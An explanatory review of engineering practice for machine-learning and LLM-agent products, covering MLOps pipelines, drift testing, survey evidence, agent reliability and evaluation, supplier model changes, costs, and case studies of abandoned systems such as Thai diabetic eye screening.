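Agile planning assumes that a team can estimate roughly how long a task will take, which is rarely possible when it is looking for a signal in the data. Teams usually adapt by running a feasibility study with a time limit, after which managers decide whether to continue. *Agile System Development Lifecycle for AI Systems* places such studies, which agile teams call spikes, in a preparatory release before normal development. It mainly proposes that, before choosing any technology, teams describe the human decision they want to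 automate, including who makes it, with what information and with what biases. It demonstrates this only on an example scenario about insurance claims, so there are no results to judge. Some teams avoid fixed sprints altogether, and a third of Kalinowski and colleagues' respondents used Kanban, in which a team takes on new work whenever it has finished something.

Grote and Bogner's experience suggests that a feasibility study can save time. They wanted minute-by-minute prices for 4,927 shares, but their supplier allowed only 500 files a day, so the download would have taken 237 days. They cut the list to 707 shares, which would have taken 34 days, and stopped after about 400. None of the models they trained on these data was precise enough, and they switched to daily prices. They advise building a satisfactory model on a small, clean sample before spending much time on the rest of the data.

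### From a data change to a monitored release

An MLOps pipeline links these adapted practices into a chain of largely automatic steps. *Towards practicable Machine Learning development using AI Engineering Blueprints* (Weeger, Stiehl and colleagues, 2025) outlines a four-part pipeline for defining requirements, preparing data, training the model and releasing the software. The invoice model shows how a change in the data could pass through such a pipeline.

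In March, the company gains several building firms as customers and sends 2,000 invoices, many of them to builders. The pipeline first checks the new records for completeness and finds 40 without a due date. It keeps them out of the training data and alerts an engineer, who repairs the billing software.

Next, the pipeline tests for drift by comparing the March invoices with the 8,000 that the model trained on. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common method, finds the amount at which the share of smaller invoices differs most between the two sets. Here that amount is $500, with 30 percent of the training invoices below it but only 18 percent of the March invoices, a gap of 0.12. If nothing had changed, the largest gap would exceed 0.034 (1.36 × √((8,000 + 2,000) / (8,000 × 2,000))) only one time in twenty. The pipeline raises an alert, and an engineer confirms that the builders are real customers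 and that the data are correct.

The test becomes more sensitive as the samples grow. With 100,000 invoices in each set, a gap of 0.006 would trigger an alert, even though it would hardly affect the predictions. Practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) complained of false alarms and difficulty setting alert thresholds.

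The company can't retrain the model yet, because customers have thirty days to pay and nobody knows which of them will be late. In early June, when the outcomes for March and April are known, the pipeline saves a numbered copy of the data and prepares the inputs with the same code that the live system uses. It then trains a new model and records the versions of the data, code and settings. It compares the new model with the current one on 2,000 recent invoices that it kept out of training.

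| Slice of the test invoices | Number | Current model right | First new model right | Second new model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customers | 1,400 | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Builders | 400 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Other new customers | 200 | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| All | 2,000 | 77.8% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The first new model is better overall but 10 points worse for other new customers, so the gate blocks it. The data scientist finds that the code fills in missing payment histories with the average for all customers. Builders pay later than most customers, so they raised the average, and the model now predicts that every new customer will pay late. She marks missing histories as missing instead, and the second new model passes the gate.

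The new model runs in shadow mode for two weeks, which shows whether it is fast enough and whether live inputs match those prepared for training. The company then uses it for a tenth of its customers. If nothing goes wrong, the company uses it for everyone, while keeping the old model ready.

Monitoring covers response times and errors immediately, the mix of inputs and predictions within days, and accuracy after a month, when the first payments are due. Teams also need facts from outside the software to interpret these measurements. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a focus-group study of 37 practitioners in seven organisations, found that they record customer segments and business outcomes as well as technical data.

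### How widely teams use these practices

In Kalinowski and colleagues' data from early 2022, 71 percent of respondents said their organisation had no MLOps practices. On average, respondents estimated that fewer than 40 percent of deployed models had any monitoring. Seventeen percent said their projects had no written requirements, and 11 percent said their projects did not consider qualities such as speed or reliability at all. Project leaders and data scientists most often handled the requirements, and only 11 percent of respondents said a requirements engineer did.

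Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, analysed the same survey in more detail and found that the share of deployed projects with monitoring varied widely between respondents. A third of respondents said that fewer than one in five deployed projects had monitoring, and 19 percent said that at least four in five did.

Naveed and colleagues' figures are newer and look much better. Of their 91 respondents, 77 percent monitored systems in production. Of all respondents, 47 percent used automated tools, 19 percent monitored by hand, 9 percent relied on complaints and comments from users, and 2 percent combined methods.

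The two surveys measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that monitoring has spread. A practitioner who monitors one system in ten counts fully towards the 77 percent but adds only a tenth as much to the older average as one who monitors every system. Naveed and colleagues also recruited respondents, mostly through LinkedIn, for a survey about monitoring, which people who do no monitoring had less reason to answer. They did not ask about written requirements or MLOps in general, so their survey provides no newer figures for either.

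Teams that have monitoring can still be slow to respond. About 40 percent of respondents needed three days or more to find and fix a problem in a live system, and only 16 percent needed less than a day.

In Serban and colleagues' older data, respondents completely or mostly followed half of the practices designed for machine learning, 48 percent of ordinary software practices, and 42 percent of ordinary practices adapted for machine learning. Among the ordinary practices, teams readily used shared development platforms and task lists (ranks 8 and 9) but neglected automatic checks on code quality (rank 24). The adapted practices may lag because they require knowledge of both fields.

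### Evidence that the practices help

Simple comparisons between teams that follow a practice and teams that don't can be misleading. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, about 75 percent of respondents who monitored their systems reported problems in production, compared with about 48 percent of those who did not. Monitoring is unlikely to have caused the problems, since teams that monitor notice more of them and teams that have had problems are more likely to start monitoring.

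Serban and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to link practices to outcomes. They asked respondents to rate their teams on agility, software quality, effective teamwork, and traceability (the ability to trace a model's outputs back to its data and settings). They then predicted each rating from a few related practices. Their simplest models accounted for 75 to 98 percent of the variation in the ratings, but such models accounted for only 44 to 71 percent when tested on respondents whose answers were not used to fit them. More flexible models accounted for 78 to 90 percent.

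These are strong associations, but the same person reported the practices and rated the effects in a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. Someone who is proud of their team may rate both highly. Some of the links are also nearly true by definition. The practice that mattered most for traceability was logging each prediction with the model's version and inputs, which is more or less what traceability means. Larger teams followed more practices and may have other advantages. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived effects and have not shown that these match actual ones.

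Google's ML Test Score, which Eric Breck and colleagues published in 2017, rates a team's readiness for production. *Project smells* (2022) describes it as 28 tests and monitoring requirements in several categories. A team adds up its points in each category, and its final score is the lowest of these sums. A team with 6 points for its data tests, 5 for its model tests and none for monitoring would score 0. This rule makes sense if one missing safeguard can ruin a system. However, the score records which practices a team follows and doesn't measure whether teams with high scores release more systems or have fewer failures.

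Grote and Bogner provide more direct evidence because they applied ten practices to a real system and recorded the effect of each. They rated one practice very effective, seven effective, one neutral and one ineffective. The table lists six of the ten.

| Practice | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Working with outside experts | A stockbroker changed the system's goal, and an engineer's advice made the model over 20 times faster and 1.5 points more precise | Very effective |
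| Automated data checks | Found 137 missing days in the records of 17 out of 716 shares | Effective |
| Reviewing the training code | Led to a change that raised precision from 59 to 61 percent but added two bugs | Effective |
| Automated search for the best model settings | Raised precision by more than 4 percent in some cases | Effective |
| Logging predictions | Helped to raise precision from 62 to 66 percent, but was otherwise of little use | Neutral |
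| Choosing one simple measure of success | No simple measure captured profit, so they had to build a simulation | Ineffective |

The last practice was the most widely followed of the 29 in Serban and colleagues' survey. Teams may adopt it because precision and accuracy are easy to calculate, even when, as here, they are poor measures of how well the system serves its purpose.

The gains in precision are harder to judge because most are smaller than the 5 points by which precision could vary between test sets, and the researchers give no margin of error. One person did most of the development over three months, and the researchers rated their own work. They think continuous measurement would have proved its value over several months of operation, but they did not run the system that long. No second team built the same system in the usual way, so the study can't show how much the practices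 contributed.

Other proposals have had less testing. Weeger and colleagues plan to try their pipeline designs in field projects at small and medium-sized firms and to interview the developers, but they have published only the plan. Of the 18 methods that Trabelsi and colleagues compared, eight had industrial case studies and three had no validation. A case study can show that a method is usable without showing that it is better than the alternatives.

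None of these studies measures the share of projects that reach production. Researchers have not shown that this share is larger for teams with better engineering practices.

Kalinowski and colleagues' survey could provide a rough first test, because it covered both MLOps practices and production rates and its raw data are public. But only 49 respondents had such practices, compared with 119 who did not. If individual production rates have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Even a clear difference might not mean that MLOps raises production rates, because companies with many models in production have more reason to invest in it.

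A controlled trial would show whether these practices raise the production rate, but it would need many projects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 55 percent, researchers would have to assign about 390 projects at random to each group. Few companies run that many, and their managers would have to accept that each team's practices were chosen at random.

Researchers would also have to count projects from a fixed stage. Suppose a company builds 100 prototypes and ships 45. If feasibility studies had stopped 30 of the 55 failed projects before anyone built a prototype, the company would have shipped 45 of 70, or 64 percent. The production rate would have been 19 percentage points higher with no more systems in use. The company would still have saved the cost of 30 prototypes, which a trial could measure directly.

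### Adapted practice or a new discipline

Kalinowski and colleagues conclude that companies should adapt existing software practices and spread them more widely. Others see a new field, often called AI engineering. Grote and Bogner quote a definition from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in which the field combines software engineering with systems engineering, computer science and human-centred design.

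Serban and colleagues classify 6 of the 29 practices in their catalogue as ordinary software engineering, 8 as adapted and 15 as new. They added the six ordinary practices only after noticing that the machine learning literature left them out. Several of the "new" practices, such as agreeing on a clear objective and writing reusable scripts, are also familiar. On this evidence, well over half of good practice in machine learning is ordinary engineering or close to it.

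The reviews of requirements engineering give more support to the view that AI-based systems need new methods, since many of the studies they cover propose them. This is weak evidence of need, however, because researchers can publish a new method more easily than a report that an old one worked. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues classified 74 of the 126 studies they reviewed as solution proposals. They conclude that existing techniques could be adapted but that standard processes and tools have not been.

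The bugs in the trading system were all ordinary, including an infinite loop, a rounding error and the two duplicated lines. The researchers found them through code review, debugging and similar methods. But seeing that 99.5 percent accuracy was a warning sign took some knowledge of machine learning. Deciding whether a new model is good enough to release also requires statistical methods that are old but that many programmers don't learn. For these jobs, a team needs people from both fields more than it needs a new discipline.

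Choosing what to predict, a step that Trabelsi and colleagues found almost unsupported, is the strongest case for new methods. The company with the invoice model has assumed that it should predict who will pay late. Some of those customers will pay late whatever the company does, so reminders to them are wasted. The company might do better to predict which customers would pay sooner if reminded, which would require data on similar customers who did and did not receive reminders. Ordinary requirements engineering would record the goal of getting paid on time, but it has no method for working out the better prediction from that goal.

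## Products built on general-purpose models

The company with the invoice model needed 8,000 old invoices and a data scientist before it could predict anything. Suppose it now wants software to answer customers' emails about their bills. A programmer buys access to a general-purpose model, writes a page of instructions, tries them on thirty old emails and has a prototype by the end of the week.

A project built on a general-purpose model skips training and most of the data work, along with some of the problems they cause. For example, a team with no training set can't have training-serving skew. But training and data work took only about half of a project's effort in Kalinowski and colleagues' survey, so at least half the effort would remain. Teams can build a prototype much sooner without finishing the product much sooner. Bain found that among executives disappointed by generative AI, about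 a third said it had worked in the pilot but did not scale, and about as many said it had cost more to develop than they expected.

Cheap prototypes also lower the share of projects that reach production. A company that used to build 10 prototypes and ship 5 might now build 40 and ship 10, which doubles the number of systems it ships but cuts its rate from 50 to 25 percent. Some of the agent projects that Gartner expects companies to cancel by the end of 2027 may be cheap experiments of this kind.

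The company still has to decide what counts as a good reply, connect the assistant to the billing software and settle what it may do there. The company also pays for every use and depends on a supplier that can change the model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, passes on the advice to check whether a single request to the model, with the relevant documents and a few examples, does the job well enough before building an agent.

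### How much freedom agents had in 2025

Pan and colleagues provide the best first-hand evidence on working agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in production and 6 with a pilot, and received 306 valid responses to an online survey. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

Most of these agents had little freedom. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68 percent said their agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It chooses only how to carry out each part. Only one team let its agent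 explore freely, and it did so only in an isolated test environment.

If the 60 answers had come from a random sample, the true value behind the 68 percent figure could be between about 56 and 80 percent. But Pan and colleagues recruited through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks. They also left out abandoned systems, which may have had the same limits. Research prototypes in the full survey took many more steps, so either teams limit agents in order to release them, or more ambitious agents never reach production. The interviews favour the first explanation, because teams described the limits as a deliberate choice.

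Teams also restricted what their agents could access and change. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can read data and write a report, but an engineer makes the repair. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Others can change things only in a test environment until their work passes a set of checks. The billing assistant could similarly draft an extension of the payment deadline for a clerk to approve.

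Permissions matter because 69 percent of the agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though only 29 respondents answered that question. The interviewed teams focused less on security than on correct output, and relied on restrictions like these to keep their agents secure. In Bain's survey, concern about data security and privacy rose over the year to late 2025, while most other concerns eased. The increase was largest at companies that had moved from pilots to production.

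### Checking output that has no single right answer

Many different replies to a disputed bill could be acceptable, so a program can't just compare the assistant's email with a stored answer. Of the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent had people check the output and 52 percent had another model grade it. Three quarters of those who used a model also used people. In two of the interviewed teams, the grading model gave each answer a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample was needed to catch bad answers that the grader had scored highly.

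Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks. Regulated fields have little public data, and one team spent months collecting and labelling its own. Some errors also take time to discover. The team with the insurance agent learns of one when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is late. Coding agents are easier to check because engineers can compile the code and run its tests. This may be one reason software development had the highest share of pilots reaching production at scale in Bain's survey, although programmers may also adopt such tools sooner.

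A team that does build a test set has to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the variance of the measured success rate as (τ² + v/N)/M, for M tasks with N attempts at each. τ² is the variance of the true success rate across tasks, and v is the average variance due to luck within a task.

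Suppose the billing assistant handles 70 percent of emails correctly on average, and its true rate varies between emails with a standard deviation of 30 points. Then τ² is 0.09 and v is 0.12. Testing 50 emails once each gives a standard error of 6.5 points. Testing each of the 50 emails 20 times, for 1,000 attempts in all, reduces it to 4.4 points, while testing 200 different emails once each reduces it to 3.2. However, repeated attempts are the only way to find out whether the assistant gets the same email right every time.

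Test sets can contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known test of customer service agents, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

After release, a team needs a record of each step its agent takes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for searching many sources. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the engineers couldn't tell whether it had searched for the wrong thing, picked poor sources or run into a broken tool. They found the causes only after recording each run in detail.

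### What developers check before they choose a model

A company that builds its product on someone else's model has to judge that model. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied how people who build software on pretrained models judge them. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and categorized 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems.

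Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their software for AI failures, but only five had looked into the model's known weaknesses, for example in research papers or published tests. Half relied on model suppliers to prevent failures. This may be reasonable for general faults such as offensive language, but a supplier can't test how its model handles one company's invoices.

The survey is less useful for judging which difficulties matter most, because average agreement was similar for all eleven. Respondents rated how far they agreed with each on a scale of 1 to 5, and every average fell between 3.72 and 4.26. Poor documentation, too few staff and a lack of monitoring tools were all near the top.

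The incidents suggest that developers underrate the risk of misuse. Unreliable models, which developers did worry about, played a part in 50.3 percent of the incidents. In 30.9 percent, people used software irresponsibly or in ways its makers had not intended, such as dismissing employees on a program's advice with nobody reviewing it. Survey respondents rated such misuse the least important of the eight concerns on their list. An incident can belong to more than one category. The comparison is loose, because 43 percent of the incidents involved image recognition, including self-driving cars, while only 15 percent of the respondents' projects did.

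### How errors add up over many steps

Limiting the number of steps an agent takes makes sense because each added step is another chance for an error. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent can't recover from one, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98 percent per step, 5 steps all succeed 90 percent of the time, 10 steps 82 percent and 20 steps 67 percent. For 20 steps to all succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.7 percent of the time.

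Checking and retrying greatly change this. If a checker catches a share c of the wrong steps and the agent retries each of those once, a step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × c × p. The table applies this formula to a task of 20 steps, each with a 98 percent chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The middle column assumes that all errors are random, so a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. The last column assumes that half of the errors are on steps the model would always get wrong.

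| Share of wrong steps the checker catches | Tasks that succeed if all errors are bad luck | Tasks that succeed if half the errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 81% | 74% |
| 80% | 92% | 78% |
| 100% | 99% | 82% |

A perfect checker is useful even when errors repeat. With one, 18 percent of tasks stop at a step that has failed twice, and the software can pass them to a clerk. Without one, a third of tasks go wrong without anyone being told.

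A person can also do the checking. If a clerk reviews the agent's work after every five steps and fixes nine out of ten faulty stretches, 96 percent of the 20-step tasks succeed. But the clerk has to review each task four times, which takes up some of the time the agent saves.

Having a second model review every step doubles the number of requests from 20 to 40, while retries add fewer than one on average. But retrying can do harm. If a step sent a refund and then returned an error, a second attempt may send the refund again, so the check has to come before any action the company can't undo.

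### One correct answer and consistent correctness

Researchers can measure how often errors repeat. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. From six attempts at each question, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

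The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter test. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on a single attempt and got 16 in a row right 92.4 percent of the time. If its errors were scattered at random, the second figure would be only 70 percent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

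When one correct answer in four attempts was enough, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent, while that of the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rose from 68.7 to 83.6 percent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from answers that varied between attempts.

These scores overstate how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models also answered in one go, without tools. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to office work in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their agents made 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated requests, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program then checked whether the agents had changed the right records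 and no others.

Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, completed 66.5 percent of attempts and got 47.5 percent of the requests right all 20 times. If every request had the same 66.5 percent chance of success, only about 0.03 percent would have succeeded all 20 times. So the model could do nearly half of the requests dependably and had trouble with the rest. A company that could tell in advance which kinds of request the agent handles dependably could leave those to it and send the others to its staff.

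A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89 percent of the requests at least once in 20 attempts but only 11 percent in all 20. Retries would greatly improve its results if someone could tell which attempt had worked, but often nobody could, because many failed attempts changed a record and then ended normally. On average, about 80 percent of failures involved trouble with tools, such as an agent failing to recover from an unsuccessful lookup and sometimes carrying on as if it had worked.

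### When the supplier changes the model

Unlike a company that trains its own model, one that uses a supplier's model may have to switch models on the supplier's schedule. Kelly and colleagues used Google's newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in mid-2026. Before they ran the final tests, Google had retired it and was sending requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Pan and colleagues heard that switching to a new model can break an agent, because the agent's instructions and tests suit the old model. For this reason, one team kept older models running alongside newer ones. Few teams trained a model further, partly because they would have to repeat the work for each new version.

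A newer model can be worse at a particular job. In the test by Li, Ko and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 65.4 percent of attempts, the later GPT-5.6 Sol 61.9 percent and the still later GPT-6 Astra 58.3 percent. On car insurance, GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points lower than GPT-5.4. All the models received the same instructions, so a team that rewrote the instructions for the new model might recover some of the loss. Anthropic's models improved over a similar period, from 32.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.

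Before it switches models, a company can rerun a fixed set of test tasks to find out which of these will happen to its own product, much as an MLOps release gate compares an old and a new model. The 15 teams without such a set would have to rely on expert opinion or a trial on live users.

The company's own updates are harder to release too. An ordinary program usually finishes a request in seconds, so engineers can swap versions between requests. The Claude Research agents ran for much longer, and an update could reach them halfway through a task.

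### Running costs

An agent's cost grows faster than its number of steps, because the model usually rereads the earlier steps each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that suppliers charge for), the model reads 15,000 tokens over 5 steps and 210,000 over 20. Four times as many steps therefore cost 14 times as much, unless the supplier discounts repeated text.

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered the cost of running their agents negligible, because the agents saved nurses and senior engineers time. Tinkoff and colleagues found more concern in McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, in which one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, explains that the price per token has fallen but token use has risen faster.

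The two results are compatible because an agent that costs several dollars can pay for itself if it saves a nurse an hour, but not if it answers a routine email. Costs don't seem to have deterred many companies, since sixty percent of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

### Which obstacles from 2025 remain

Mainly large companies extended their use of agents in 2026. Among McKinsey's respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. These are shares of organisations, not of agent projects. Larger firms may find it easier to pay for the testing and integration that remain after the prototype, though the survey didn't test this explanation. The share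 of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit stayed at about 37 percent.

Coding agents have also made it easier to build software in-house. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or feature because it could build its own with such agents. The NANDA report's finding that bought tools do better than built ones predates this change.

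Limited model capability is the obstacle that has shrunk most. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 8 percent of the car insurance attempts, and Claude Opus 5 completed 66 percent. On Kelly and colleagues' stricter test, the score rose from 49.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The step limits of 2025 are therefore probably out of date. A model that succeeds at each step 99.5 percent of the time can take 20 steps with about the same overall success rate as a model that takes 5 steps at 98 percent.

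Inconsistency is a more disputed case. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and concluded that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more realistically. But their results still varied from run to run, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

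Part of this conclusion depends on how they measure consistency. A task that succeeds with probability p scores (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. A model that goes from never completing a task to nearly always completing it becomes less consistent by this measure. This measure is useful for studying reliability separately from ability, but a company deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how many tasks it gets right every time. The gains from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 suggest this number is rising quickly.

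The gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably still matters most for agents that work unattended. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable working on its own. If the billing assistant drafts 1,000 replies a day and 100 are bad, a clerk can correct them, but an unattended assistant would send them.

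Evaluation has probably changed least. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who work on products built on existing models, and reports that these people still have to judge qualities that are hard to define and specific to each product. With a better model, a team still has to decide what counts as a good reply to an angry customer. Better models may also make checking harder, since a reviewer who finds one bad draft in a hundred is more likely to stop reading closely than one who finds ten.

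Pan and colleagues say they are now auditing deployed systems directly. Unlike the 2025 answers, an audit could show whether teams have relaxed their step limits as models improved.

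## Reports of systems that were dropped or failed in use

A case report can follow one system from its test results until its owners abandoned it or found that it didn't work, whereas a survey answer reduces a failed project to a phrase such as "poor data". But the cases available depend on who collects them. Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh gathered abandoned systems from two sources for *To Build or Not to Build?*, and the causes in one were almost the opposite of those in the other.

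### Abandoned systems from two sources

The first source was the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the field describing each organisation's response for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" and found 143 entries. They removed 52, many because the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back. Organisations had dropped 77 of the remaining 91 systems (85 percent) after deployment.

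The second source was an online survey of practitioners recruited through professional networks. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that respondents thought their organisation should have abandoned. Only one of the 12 had been deployed.

| Cause that contributed | Public repository (91 systems) | Practitioner survey (17 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
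| Objections from users, staff, experts or the public | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational problems, such as changing priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or skills | 4 | 9 |

A system can have several causes. Both numbers are shown where the paper's text and table disagree. One discrepancy may have a simple explanation, since 23 is also the number of systems that performed poorly according to the text. The discrepancies don't affect the contrast between the columns.

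Of the 17 survey cases, 14 had development problems (95 percent confidence interval about 59 to 94 percent), compared with less than 30 percent of cases in the repository. Even with so few survey cases, this difference is much too large to be chance. It comes mostly from how cases get into each collection. The repository depends on published reports, but journalists rarely hear about a model that never left a test server, and such a model can't have treated anyone unfairly.

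Suppose organisations drop 1,000 systems, 100 of them over ethical concerns and 900 for other reasons. If the press reports half of the first group and one in 150 of the second, a repository built from those reports will contain 50 ethical cases and 6 others. Ethical concerns will account for 89 percent of its entries, as they do in the real repository, but only 10 percent of all the systems dropped.

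The survey has its own bias because practitioners chose which projects to describe, and some may find it easier to report that the data were too sparse than that the system would have harmed people. Organisations' public explanations can be selective too. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, of spreading misinformation, but a spokesperson's statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. A researcher who relied on that statement would record cost as the only reason Alpaca was dropped.

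The survey, unlike the repository, shows how long a team may continue with a project that has an early flaw. Four respondents had trouble obtaining the correct answers that a model needs to learn from, and two of them stopped only when they were training or evaluating a model. Stopping early can be healthy screening, but these two teams had already done several more phases of work.

One of the five systems that continued against a respondent's judgement was meant to extract details from property leases. The respondent had warned that it would invent some of the details, but the client wanted a solution that used AI.

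A system reported as abandoned may continue in another place or in a reduced form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the analysis of applicants' faces and kept the rest.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, so Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60 percent of people with diabetes every year. The country had about 4.5 million patients but 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere.

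Google had trained a model to read retinal photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The team considered the model as accurate as a specialist, and it could in principle return a result within ten minutes. It turned out to matter that all the test images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to read.

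Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system. To protect its accuracy, Google had designed the software to reject poor photographs. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a magazine article on the study, the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs.

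The software also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said her clinic had seen only ten patients in the first two hours.

The old process was also slow, though it is unclear how slow. The magazine article gives a wait of up to ten weeks. Beede and colleagues found that specialists usually replied within one or two weeks, but also that nurses often sent their pictures in batches covering several weeks, which would explain part of the difference. Nurses also hoped to use the model's results to support their own readings, which doctors sometimes dismissed.

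The evidence suggests the cause was a mismatch between the test and the clinics, not an inaccurate model. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the patients without sight-threatening disease. The researchers still concluded that anyone introducing such a system on a large scale must take workflows and local conditions into account.

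The software has since gone into routine use in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared its results with ophthalmologists' grades for a random sample of 4,537 of these patients. The software had sent every patient with severe disease to a doctor. It had also rejected 947 photographs (20.9 percent), almost the same share as in Thailand. The ophthalmologists found only 596 (13.1 percent) unreadable, so they could read at least 351 (37 percent) of the photographs the software had rejected. It rejected photographs of patients over 60 about twice as often as those of younger patients.

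The Indian programme continued even though one photograph in five was rejected. Staff took up to three pictures of each eye, and widened the patient's pupils with drops if none was clear. At many sites an ophthalmologist also reviewed the cases by video link or in person. The Thai clinics may have needed a better procedure for bad photographs more than a better model. This comparison is only suggestive, because the countries and clinics differ in other ways, and staff of Google and of the hospital group that runs the programme helped write the Indian study.

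In Thailand the system is still far from the ministry's goal. In October 2024, Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it was licensing the model to partners in both countries, who still had to obtain local approval. Google (2025) set a target of about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years. That is about 100,000 a year, while screening 60 percent of 4.5 million patients would take 2.7 million.

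AI eye-screening software has spread slowly in the United States too. Regulators cleared the first such product in 2018. Between 2019 and 2023, a database covering 107 million American patients recorded 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI eye screening, or about one for every 31,000 patients.

### Imaging models for COVID-19

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, researchers around the world trained models to detect it in chest X-rays and CT scans. Studies that used standard types of neural network on X-rays reported accuracies of 88 to 99 percent.

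In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a review of this research, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper on such models from January to early October of that year. Of the 415 that seemed relevant, they kept 319 after reading them in full. They excluded 258 of these because the methods were not described well enough to be repeated, and examined the other 61 in detail. They judged none of the models ready for clinical use.

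Sixteen of the 61 papers made the mistake of comparing adult COVID-19 patients with children aged one to five who had pneumonia, whose scans came from a public dataset. For example, a model that had learned only to recognise adults would get every case right in a test on 500 adults with COVID-19 and 500 children without it. In a hospital with 1,000 adult patients, 100 of them infected, the same model would flag all 1,000 and be wrong about 900.

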